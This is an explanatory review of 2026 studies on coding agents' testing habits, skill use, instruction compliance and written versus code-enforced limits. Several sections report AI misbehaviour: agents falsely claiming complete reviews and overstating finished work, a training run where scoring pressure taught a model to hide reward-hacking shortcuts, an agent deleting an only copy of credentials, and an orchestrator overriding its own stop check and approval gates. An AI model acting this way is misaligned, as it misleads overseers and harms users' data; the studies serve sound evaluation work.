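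A project's existing tests may already run the changed lines, so leaving the tests alone isn't always a fault. Dipongkor and colleagues ran the test suites for the merged pull requests they could build and found that existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the changed lines in Java but only 27.0 percent in Python. In 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so passing those tests was no evidence that the change worked.

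When agents' pull requests included tests, those tests raised coverage of the new lines in only 35.9 percent of cases in Java and 22.5 percent in Python. The Java figure understates the agents' performance, because existing tests already covered every changed line in 42.2 percent of cases. There was much more room to improve coverage in Python. Three quarters of the Python pull requests with no gain did add new tests, but those tests ran other code, and the researchers don't know why.

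Coverage also doesn't always reflect the value of a good test. In the shop, a test for an order without a code would expose the crash, but it wouldn't raise coverage because the TEN test already runs every line.

The biggest gap was in error handling, the code that deals with things going wrong. In error-handling blocks, 86.0 percent of the new lines in Java and 81.0 percent in Python were not run by any test. A program can work in a demonstration without running these lines.

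### Developers skip tests too

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison with human developers. It covers 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. In 18,375 of them, one of the same five agents left a trace, such as a branch name or a co-author line. The paper calls these agent-supported because people usually worked on them too. It treats the other 95,759 as human-authored, although some developers may have used an agent that left no trace.

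Tests changed in 60.1 percent of the agent-supported pull requests and 59.4 percent of the human-authored ones. On those figures, agents and developers skip tests about equally often. But the comparison pools all the repositories, which can hide a difference within each one.

Suppose agents and developers each make 100 pull requests across two projects, one of which tests much more than the other. The table shows how many of the pull requests change tests.

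| | Developers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Project that tests a lot | 60 of 75 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Project that tests little | 10 of 25 (40%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Both together | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Agents change tests ten percentage points more often in each project. The overall rates are equal only because agents do more of their work in the project with little testing.

Milanese and colleagues found the same pattern. Among pull requests of the same size in the same repository, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high for agent-supported pull requests as for human-authored ones. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) For a 50-line change in a typical repository, their model predicts that 56.4 percent of agent-supported pull requests change tests, compared with 43.8 percent of human-authored ones.

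Agent-supported pull requests changed tests more often in 272 of the 391 repositories, but less often in 114. The difference was smaller in projects where nearly everyone already tests.

Whether agents skip tests "by default" depends on the standard. They fall well short of an engineer who tests every change, which is the standard Osmani has in mind, but they seem to skip tests less than the developers who work on the same project. A skill that holds agents to the higher standard could still be useful, but it can't be justified by claiming that agents are unusually careless.

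### More new tests, less maintenance

Agents and developers also do different kinds of testing work. Milanese and colleagues estimate that, in a typical repository, agent-supported pull requests are about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than human-authored ones to add a test, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing test, and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one.

One possible reason is that an agent can write a new test from the current change, but has to work out what an old test was for before changing it. Developers may also give agents tasks that call for new tests. Whatever the reason, a team that relies on agents could accumulate tests that nobody keeps up to date.

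The new tests look fairly ordinary. Among agents' tests, 6.4 percent lacked an explicit check of the result, compared with 10.6 percent of developers' tests. This is evidence against the worry that agents mostly write empty tests, though `assert True` would count as a check here. Among the pull requests that changed both tests and program code, the researchers detected no difference between agents and developers in how well the tests covered the code changes.

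In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests covered 44.5 percent of the code in the classes they ran, compared with 55.6 percent for developers' tests. But only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so this result needs to be confirmed with a larger sample.

### The rise in testing during 2025

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) studied agents' pull requests in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31 percent in January 2025 to 52 percent in July.

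Part of that rise comes from a change in the mix of agents developers used. All the pull requests from January were Devin's, and Devin's rate stayed near a third throughout. By July, Codex accounted for more than two thirds of pull requests. But Codex's own rate also rose, from 31 percent in May to 58 percent in July, and Copilot's rose from 35 to 44 percent.

The rate nearly doubled in two months, so it can't be a fixed trait of coding agents. New models, new default instructions or more demanding users could each have raised it.

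How often agents include tests also depends on the task. Codex included tests in 55 percent of its pull requests for new features, 36 percent of its bug fixes and 8 percent of its documentation changes. Documentation changes rarely need tests, but without a test for a bug fix, the same bug can return unnoticed.

### What a pull request leaves out

A pull request doesn't show whether the agent decided to write a test, the user asked for it, or an instruction file required it. The higher rate in agent-supported work could therefore reflect users who tell their agents to test.

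Haque and colleagues found that, among pull requests with tests, 2 percent of Codex's and 24 percent of Devin's got their first tests only after the initial submission. A reviewer may have asked for those tests, or a failing check may have prompted them. The researchers couldn't reliably tell whether the agent or a person made the later changes.

Agents usually write tests when the task asks for them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, four agents were asked to write tests. They edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, and none marked a test to be skipped. Agents on GitHub may change tests less often partly because many requests don't mention them.

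Milanese and colleagues also leave out work that teams reject or abandon, because they counted only merged pull requests. This may understate how often agents include tests. In data from Dipongkor and colleagues, teams merged 77 percent of the code changes without tests and 62 percent of those with tests, so counting only merged work would lower the share with tests from 49.6 to 44.3 percent. The mix of agents may explain some of the difference in merge rates, since Haque and colleagues found similar rates with and without tests for most agents. Neither study shows what happens to developers' unmerged work.

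A pull request shows whether tests changed, but not whether anyone ran them. An agent could run the whole suite after every edit without changing a test file, or write ten tests and run none of them. Pull requests also don't reliably show how carefully the code was reviewed. In the Milanese study, agent-supported pull requests took a median of 0.6 hours to merge, against 9.7 hours for human-authored ones. Reviewers could have barely looked, or the person who directed the agent could have already checked the work. Finding out which steps an agent took requires its session record.

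### Claims of complete work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used session records to check whether agents did the work they reported. The study gave twelve models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check on whether a payments service was ready for release. For each task, the model had to review a set of files and report what it had covered. All the files fit within each model's context limit.

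A file counted as read if even one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. This is much more direct evidence of skipped verification than the pull requests, because the instructions were explicit and the work was feasible.

When agents left a review incomplete, they said so only about a fifth of the time. They falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of these cases and didn't mention that it was incomplete in 27.5 percent. The table gives the results for five of the models, each with 100 runs.

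| Model | Read something from every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that had read something from every file missed 32.4 percent.

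When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate work to subagents, more of the reviews covered every file, but disclosure did not improve. When reviews were still incomplete, the models failed to report the gap 83 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete work than weaker ones from the same company.

These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary coding. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have made Opus's results look worse.

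An agent can also overstate its work after running the tests. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false or unsupported claims in agents' reports, and 69.3 percent of those claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

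Another agent had to make sure that a database kept its indexes, which speed up searches, whether a table was new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for some tables the code stopped before restoring the indexes, and neither test covered that case. A rule to run the tests before finishing would not have helped, because the agent had already run them.

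### Whether reward is the cause

Osmani blames skipped steps on training that rewards only a finished task. Evidence for this would have to come from changing those rewards and seeing whether agents still skip steps, or from a company that knows how it scored its own model.

A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), offers evidence of this kind. Google analyzed a training run for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. The scoring process in that run had access to the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it.

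Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while terms related to shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

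Because of the second run, this is good evidence that scoring pressure can teach a model not to mention its shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the pressure made the model take more of them, because Google's reported comparison is of what the model wrote. The run was also small and not part of any production model. Fooling a scorer is different from leaving out a spec or a test, so the finding supports the general idea that models tend towards whatever raises their score, but it doesn't confirm Osmani's version of that idea.

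OpenAI's account of an older model, o3, is more relevant. Smyth and colleagues report that the company attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its account supports the idea that at least this model tended to favour work that looks complete.

The company then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their incomplete runs. The new reward may have been too narrow to affect long reviews, or rewards may explain only part of the false claims.

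Smyth and colleagues' experiment is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. They suggest two ways training could produce overclaiming. A grader that sees only the final report might score a confident claim of completeness higher than an honest admission of a gap, which would directly reward the false claim. Or the training tasks might have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the model's claims would diverge from its work only when the work became tedious. They tested neither possibility, which they say was beyond the scope of their study.

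The pull-request studies don't fit well with the simple explanation that training rewards only working code, because agents in them added tests more often than developers on the same project. Users may have asked for the tests, or companies may already reward them. A more careful version of the reward explanation might be that agents prefer work others can see, since a new test appears in the pull request, unlike a careful reading of an old one. That would fit the data, but so would the simpler idea that new tests are easier to write.

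### Outdated tests that still pass

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, studied how agents maintain tests. They took 314 past changes from ten Java projects and removed the developers' updates to the tests. Each agent then had to find and update the affected tests and add any that were missing.

Some of the affected tests fail after such a change, and others still pass but no longer check the right thing. Suppose the shop has a test that only checks that the discount code TEN lowers the price of an order. If the owner raises the discount from ten percent to fifteen, the test would still pass even if the agent got the new rate wrong.

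The researchers tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenCode with Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They scored each on F1, which is high only if the agent finds most of the right tests and leaves most of the others alone.

| Work needed | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Repair a test that now fails | 59.9% |
| Add a missing test | 52.9% |
| Update an outdated test that still passes | 35.8% |

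In one task, a change to the jsoup library altered how it lays out HTML, causing three existing tests to fail. A fourth, `unwrap`, still passed because it removes line breaks before comparing the text, so it couldn't detect the new layout. The original developer had rewritten `unwrap` to compare the full output. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with Sonnet 4.6 all fixed the three failing tests but left `unwrap` unchanged.

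Codex's session record shows how this happened. Codex read the change, ran one group of tests, fixed the failure and added a new test. It then ran the full suite and fixed two more failures in another part of the project. It stopped once every test passed and enough of the code was covered. Shang and colleagues call this an "execute-fail-fix" loop. The loop works well for failing tests, but nothing in it gives the agent a reason to look at tests that pass.

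This is consistent with a pull towards visible completion, since a fully passing test run is a visible sign of success. But an agent that stopped once its tests passed may simply have been following the researchers' prompt, which said agents could stop when the relevant tests passed with adequate coverage. The prompt also warned that passing tests alone weren't enough.

Outdated tests are also harder to find, however the agent was trained. All seven combinations of agent and model scored within four percentage points of each other overall, which Shang and colleagues take as a sign that the task itself is the main obstacle. When the developer had changed only one test, the agents changed 3.6 on average, so they don't seem to have always taken the shortest path to a finished result.

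An ordinary program that traced which tests call the changed code found 59.1 percent of the outdated tests, while the agents found 42.2 percent on average. But across all the tasks, the program also flagged more than 39,000 tests that needed no change, so someone would still have to pick out the outdated ones.

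## Do agents carry out written procedures?

Skill authors expect an agent to follow well-written instructions most of the time. Advocates of enforced checks reply that most of the time isn't enough. Studies from 2026 partly support both views. Agents follow most of the written rules in a task but rarely all of them, and when the rules are in a skill, the agent may never open it.

### How often agents load a skill

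*AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test by Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js. Vercel gave agents a skill documenting features too new to appear in the models' training data. The agents never opened the skill in 56 percent of cases, and overall they passed no more tasks than agents without it.

The company then added a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to explore the project before opening the skill. With that line, agents opened the skill in more than 95 percent of cases. But the blunter wording "You MUST invoke the skill" made agents rely on the documentation and overlook the project. In one test, they wrote the new page correctly but missed a required change to a configuration file.

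Vercel doesn't name the models or say how many cases it ran, and its skill held reference material, not a procedure. But other studies have also found low rates, and the model seems to matter a lot. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents looked for flaws in programs that run on a blockchain. GPT-5.5, working in Codex, loaded skills in all 40 audits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same harness and skills, loaded none, and it hardly ever loaded any in other harnesses. A team that has tried its skills with only one model therefore can't assume another model will load them.

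Agents may have good reason not to open a skill. In *mimeo* (2026), they opened one in 5 of 16 runs, but the skills were profiles of well-known AI researchers, and a researcher's agenda may be of little use in a code review. With only 16 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 56 percent.

Agents also leave helpful skills unopened. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents solved fewer tasks when they had to choose among suitable skills than when the researchers told them to load every one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports that agents fail to load relevant skills from large collections.

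The people who write skill descriptions are partly to blame. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 26.4 percent of skills sampled from public GitHub projects had no description to guide the agent's choice. It also cites an experiment on 600 skills, 64 of which had descriptions that didn't get the agent to load them.

*Skill Roulette* is a registered report, a study plan published before data collection, so it has no results yet. The researchers intend to run 20,400 trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in four harnesses, varying the skill descriptions, the wording of the task and the number of other skills. One part will test whether agents run a project's tests more often without being asked when a skill for running tests is available. Osmani hopes his skills will have a similar effect.

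Until those results are available, there is no good estimate of how often the newest models load a relevant skill unprompted. Anyone who needs a particular skill can instead call it by name or use a hook to put its text into the context, as Superpowers does in some harnesses.

### ANCHOR

Agents also miss instructions they already have. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 358 tasks built from real GitHub issues, each with engineering constraints attached. For example, a developer might tell the agent to change files only in one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, add a regression test and report which commands it ran. These constraints are all in the request, so the agent doesn't have to load anything.

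Each task has about eight single constraints on average. Most tasks also have one or two items about how the constraints relate to each other, such as one action having to come before another. Programs check whatever they can, such as which files changed, and a model judges the rest from the code and the session record.

Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness did best of the 19 combinations of model and harness. It complied with 70.1 percent of individual constraints but passed every item on only 19.0 percent of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex in the OpenCode harness came second on the stricter measure, with 12.3 percent. The next table shows which constraints were hardest, averaged over seven other models in two harnesses.

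| Kind of constraint | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Dependencies and builds | 72.4% |
| Security and dangerous operations | 68.7% |
| Scope of the change | 66.6% |
| Testing | 56.6% |
| Use of tools | 55.7% |
| Workflow | 50.1% |
| Reporting | 41.0% |

The top two rows are based on only 49 constraints each, so the broader pattern is more useful than their exact order. An agent can obey many limits on scope or security by leaving something alone, but a rule about workflow or reporting requires it to do something at the right moment. Skills consist mostly of workflow and reporting rules.

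Agents had particular trouble following steps in order. They complied 46.7 percent of the time when the request asked for one step and then another, compared with 58.1 percent when they had to do both in any order. *From Plan to Action* (2026) found a similar problem in SWE-agent, a research harness whose standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. With all but one of the models tested, the agent tended to skip reproducing the bug, the step a test-first skill most depends on. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 of 32 reviews of agents' sessions reported skipped or merged steps, edits before approval, or a failure to stop at a checkpoint; one agent jumped from step 2 to step 8.

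The reasons for these failures are less certain. In *ANCHOR*, a model sorted the failures and attributed 38.2 percent to the agent not noticing the constraint and 21.9 percent to the agent giving it a lower priority. These are guesses about the agent's reasoning based on the record. The harness also makes a difference. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 58.5 percent of all items in OpenCode but 30.8 percent in Cline.

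The 19.0 percent figure probably makes agents look somewhat worse than they are. A task fails whether the agent breaks a public interface or only leaves one command out of its report. It can also fail when the agent correctly gives up a less important constraint to meet a more important one. Some constraints were impossible to meet. Five engineers who audited a sample judged 94 percent of them feasible, and if the other 6 percent are spread randomly across tasks, about four in ten tasks contain at least one.

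When the judging model disagreed with human engineers, it was usually too lenient. It sometimes accepted steps done in the wrong order, or a promise in the final report that the agent hadn't kept. Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, and a newer one might do better.

Opus 4.8 completed 43.6 percent of the tasks with the constraints and 45.3 percent without them, so the constraints hardly affected whether the code worked. But at least 24.6 percent of all tasks ended with working code and a failed item that a developer would have missed by looking only at the test results.

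### How small lapses add up

The arithmetic for Osmani's eleven skills also applies to the steps within one procedure. If an agent carries out each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes all *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*.

| Compliance per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
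| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An agent that has a 90 percent chance of following each step would complete a ten-step procedure only about a third of the time. Lee and colleagues similarly calculate that if a job needs four skills and the agent has a 60 percent chance of loading each, it loads all four about 13 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and they may well not be. In 100 runs of a ten-step skill, an agent might carry out every step in 90 runs and never open the skill in the other 10. Compliance with each step would then be 90 percent, and 90 percent of runs would be complete. If the agent instead opened the skill every time but skipped one step per run, with the skips spread evenly across the ten steps, compliance with each step would still be 90 percent, but no run would be complete.

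So you can't infer much about complete runs from average compliance unless you also know whether the lapses cluster. They probably do in *ANCHOR*, where Opus 4.8 passed 69.0 percent of all items and completed 19.0 percent of the checklists. With nine or ten independent items per task, it would have completed only about 3 percent. Clustering may not explain the whole gap, because some checklists are shorter than average and therefore easier to complete. Zhu and colleagues warn that the score depends on the length of the list and on how the items are connected.

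Agents can also recover from skipped steps. If an agent forgets to run the tests and a later review step makes it go back and run them, the final result is the same as if it had remembered. A procedure with a good check near the end can therefore succeed despite more lapses than one would expect from the table.

### A written boundary that worked

The best evidence for written instructions comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), in which Qu, Zhang and colleagues gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying up a folder, and recorded whether they did anything outside the request. One folder contained some junk files and `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything.

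In a pilot, the researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, with and without a final block of text listing what the user had authorized and what was out of scope. Nothing else restricted the agent. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the 76 runs with the block and in 13 of the 76 runs without it (17.1 percent).

With the boundary in place, the rate also fell for two other models in Claude Code, from 21.1 to 3.9 percent for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 15.8 to 3.9 percent for Sonnet 4.6. This agrees with *AM-Bench*, where agents nearly always followed restrictions they could read.

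The effect may be much smaller in general. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and when they varied the scenarios at random along several other dimensions, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. The pilot results also varied between repetitions. Without the boundary, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1 percent of runs in one and 6.6 percent in another.

The harness had a larger effect than the model in the full benchmark of 500 scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code with permission prompts off, and in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adapts its scenarios to draw out this behavior, found it in 19.51 percent of tasks across four agents and five models.

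Even so, the pilot is evidence that models do not simply ignore what they read. But its boundary was short, specific to the task, and included in the request itself. A long skill that lists a dozen actions to take in order is much harder to follow.

### An audit of nine features

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* covers both kinds of text in longer projects. Rodrigo Abdo and Pedro Brom, of the Federal Institute of Brasília, audited the records of their own work with Claude Code on nine features in seven projects, including a Fortran solver, some Python programs, two books and the paper itself. In the surviving session records, nearly all responses came from Claude Opus 5. Almost every control was an instruction to the model, so the workflow relied on what Hartman calls persuasion.

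The main agent, called the orchestrator, takes a feature through a decision record, a specification, a plan and a task list, and needs the user's approval for each. A reviewer subagent checks every document against a fixed list of defects for that stage. The orchestrator then gives each task to a new executor subagent, which receives only that task and a list of the files it may change.

After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round. If a file that no task declared has changed, the rules require the orchestrator to stop the round. The logs contain 247 of these checks. The orchestrator flagged 11 of them and stopped the round in four of those cases.

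| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | Rounds stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync software | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A test command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| An executor | 1 | 1 |

The executors mostly kept to their files. An executor left an undeclared change in the project folder only once, when it ran an unrequested syntax check and didn't remove the temporary files. But executors broke other rules by deleting temporary folders without the required confirmation and, in one case, refactoring code that wasn't part of the task. They also wrote scratch files outside the project folder, where the check doesn't detect them.

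The orchestrator had much more freedom because it ran the checks, judged the results and decided whether to stop. It usually chose to continue. In one case it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop is still in the log, but four minutes later the orchestrator was checking the next block without having heard from the authors. It also recorded some undeclared changes as clean, or took a new inventory that included them, so the 11 flagged checks are an undercount.

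Approval gates could also fail. The orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them, and took an ambiguous reply as permission to replace them. It added four tasks to a list the authors had already approved. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and sent them to executors within two minutes. The authors later had the work reversed.

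The reviewer's instructions describe "no defect found" as the normal answer, but only 5 of its 111 surviving reports gave that answer. On first review it found a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. It often objected to unsupported technical claims and to tests that nobody could run as written. Abdo and Brom didn't check whether the findings were correct, so it is unclear whether the reviewer was thorough or too strict.

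The rules call for one review per document. In the three projects with full session records, the orchestrator requested 51 additional reviews, which used 75.3 percent of the reviewer's tokens. Thirty of these came after the reviewer had reported no blocking defect, but in six of the thirty the reviewer found one in the revised document. The reviewer was supposed to judge each document independently, but the orchestrator added its own commentary to 39 of 81 review requests, including claims that it had fixed earlier problems.

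The authors contributed to the problems. They asked for changes in the middle of a round, and the workflow had no procedure for accepting them, so the orchestrator had to break a rule or refuse the request. They edited files while agents were working, and once edited a chapter that a running task was also changing. After one stop, they told the orchestrator to continue without asking at each step.

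The audit doesn't establish that a narrow task and an explicit list of files made the executors comply, because it has no comparison runs without the list or the check. The executors might have complied just as well without either. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analyzed logs that it had written itself. The examples of the orchestrator overriding its rules are more convincing, since one clear case is enough to show that this can happen.

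Abdo and Brom suggest having a program run the check and enforce the stop, though they haven't tried it. This would remove the orchestrator's discretion, but the program would have to ignore the sync software's changes, which made up more than half of those flagged and caused three of the four stops.

### The same limit in a prompt and in code

*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* comes closer to a direct comparison. Akash Dhruv and colleagues had agents translate MCFM, a particle-physics program, from Fortran to C++. One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, for up to five cycles. The team's own harness, CodeScribe, used a program to limit how many times each agent could call the model, while in Claude Code the limits were only in the prompt.

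Three of the Claude Code runs used this loop, two with Opus 5 and one with Sonnet 5. The writing agent often exceeded its limit of 30 calls, and once it made 67. None of the eight CodeScribe runs exceeded the limit, because the program enforces it. The overruns show recent models breaking a simple numerical rule during ordinary work.

Despite breaking the limit, the Claude Code loop translated about as many files as CodeScribe. With Opus 5, it translated 13 and 15 files in its two runs, and CodeScribe translated between 12 and 15. The main difference was cost, at $1.18 to $1.88 per file in Claude Code and $0.95 to $1.07 in CodeScribe. Not all of the difference comes from the limits, because the two harnesses also differ in their tools and in how they reuse earlier text. The cheaper Claude Code run also benefited from notes left by an earlier session.

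The result was different for Sonnet 5, which translated three files in every run of the loop but cost about $2 per file in CodeScribe, compared with $1.12 in the single Claude Code run. CodeScribe allows only certain shell commands, and Sonnet 5 spent much of its budget retrying commands that had failed. One Claude Code run is too few to establish the difference, but strict controls clearly add cost when a model keeps running into them.

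*MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant rather than a coding agent, reports a similar experience. Its developers tried two prompt changes to control how often the agent used its tools, and neither helped. One encouraged more thorough research. The agent evidently responded to it, as the typical number of tool calls per question rose from 10.5 to 20.5, but accuracy did not improve. A counter in the code, set to 30, then cut the highest number of calls from 43 to 31.

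A program is well suited to enforcing a limit on calls, because it counts reliably and a model may lose track in a long session. But most steps in a skill need some judgment. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found misapplied or ignored guidance in 10.0 percent of the cases with skills. Often the agent had mechanically followed sensible advice in a situation it didn't fit, and enforcing that advice more strictly would have made things worse.

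*SIGIL* (2026) turns a written skill into a program that controls the order of steps and leaves the judgment within each step to the model. In tests with four models on 11 skills in which compliance is critical, average adherence was as high as 100 percent. A program like this could have made Abdo and Brom's orchestrator stop where it was supposed to. It would have helped less with the authors' ambiguous reply about the figures, which someone still had to interpret.

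## Do skills improve the finished code?

A skill can change how an agent works without changing the code it delivers. To measure the effect on the code, researchers give an agent the same task twice, once with a skill and once without, and run the same tests on both results. Three benchmarks from 2026 used this method with public or expert-written skills. The skills made almost no difference in one benchmark, made results slightly worse in another and improved them greatly in the third.

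### 98 skills, with and without

Han and colleagues took 98 software skills from a public marketplace and paired each with a real GitHub project. For each skill, a language model wrote ten requirements, which are small development tasks the skill should help with, and turned their acceptance criteria into tests. Four combinations of harness and model then attempted every requirement with and without the skill, for 3,920 pairs of runs. A command at the start of the prompt loaded the whole skill, so no agent could fail because it hadn't opened the skill.

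A run's score is the share of checks that its code passes. If *y*₀ is the score without the skill and *y*₁ the score with it, the effect on one requirement, in percentage points, is

*d* = 100 × (*y*₁ − *y*₀)

The skill's effect is the average of its ten values of *d*.

For example, one requirement asked for four reusable workflow files for GitHub's automation service, in a folder called `ci`. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks without a skill. With a skill called github-actions-templates it passed 2 of 16, so *d* = 100 × (0.125 − 1) = −87.5. Scores fell sharply on two more of the skill's ten requirements, and the skill's average effect with Haiku 4.5 was −22.8 points. In the other three combinations the effect was between −0.6 and +2.2 points, so the skill's overall average was −5.1.

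Across all 98 skills, the average score hardly moved.

| Combination | Average score without the skill | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 in Codex | 77.6% | 77.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 in Claude Code | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| All four together | 76.6% | 76.9% |

In 69.2 percent of the pairs, the runs with and without the skill had identical test results. In about half of those pairs, both runs passed every check, so there was nothing for the skill to improve. In the other half, both runs failed the same checks.

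At the other extreme, 240 pairs differed by 50 points or more, with 122 gains and 118 losses. Each condition ran only once, so some of these swings would probably have appeared if the agent had attempted the task twice without a skill.

### What ten requirements can detect

Han and colleagues used a sign-flip test to decide whether a skill had a real effect. If a skill makes no difference, chance determines which of the two runs scores higher, so each *d* was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of signs. The test calculates the average for each combination and counts how many of these averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one. If fewer than 5 percent are, the effect counts as statistically significant.

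With only ten requirements, the test misses many real effects. Suppose a skill causes failures on three requirements and leaves the other seven unchanged. Flipping the sign of a zero difference has no effect, so only the 2³ = 8 sign combinations for the three failures matter. Two of these, all negative and all positive, are as extreme as the real result, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25, however severe the failures are. A skill has to affect at least six requirements to reach significance, even if every change is in the same direction. This is why github-actions-templates counts as having no detectable effect with Haiku 4.5.

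Six skills did reach significance overall.

| Skill | What it covers | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| viper-configuration | A Go library for reading settings | +17.7 |
| go-testify-patterns | A Go testing library | +4.9 |
| junit5-testing | A Java testing framework | +3.9 |
| fastapi-patterns | A Python web framework | +3.2 |
| grafana-dashboards | A tool for monitoring dashboards | −3.0 |
| asyncio-patterns | Python's library for concurrent tasks | −17.0 |

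But 98 tests at the 5 percent level would produce about five significant results even if no skill had any effect, and six or more would occur roughly a third of the time. The first and last rows are the most believable, because their effects are large and in the same direction in all four combinations. Any of the middle four could be due to chance.

The same caution applies to the finding that a skill's value depends on the harness and model. With Kimi-K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. Six skills helped in all four combinations of harness and model, and five hurt in all four. If helping and hurting were equally likely by chance, about six skills would fall in each group (98 ÷ 16), so this pattern could also appear if most skills had no effect and the differences were noise.

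### An omitted step and a misplaced file

Individual cases show how skills work more clearly than the averages do. The program required for viper-configuration reads settings from several places in a fixed order of priority. All 40 runs with the skill used the Viper library, compared with only 20 of the runs without it. In many of the rest, the agent wrote its own settings loader, which passed the agent's tests but failed the benchmark's. With the skill, the score on one requirement rose from 26.7 to 93.3 percent.

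The test favored this skill, since the model wrote the requirements from the skill itself. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements test each skill's stated functions and don't represent the requests developers normally make. The result shows that a skill can help with a task that suits it, but provides little evidence of how often such tasks come up.

The vitest-unit-testing skill comes closest in the study to what Osmani hopes for. Vitest is a testing tool for JavaScript, and the projects started without the software they depended on, so the test command failed. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the missing software in only four of ten runs, and in the other six it submitted code it hadn't tested with that command. With the skill, it installed the software and ran the tests in all ten runs, and its average score rose by 41.3 points.

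The other three combinations already installed the tools in nine or ten runs without being told, so the skill had little to add. This fits the sceptics' argument about marginal value. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* similarly advises that once a model passes a skill's tests without the skill, the skill may no longer be necessary.

In the github-actions-templates case, the skill's advice was sound but didn't fit the task. The skill contains a template for the kind of file the task required, and the template's first line places the file in `.github/workflows`, where GitHub looks for a project's own workflows. The task required a different folder, but the agent followed the template, so the tests couldn't find the files.

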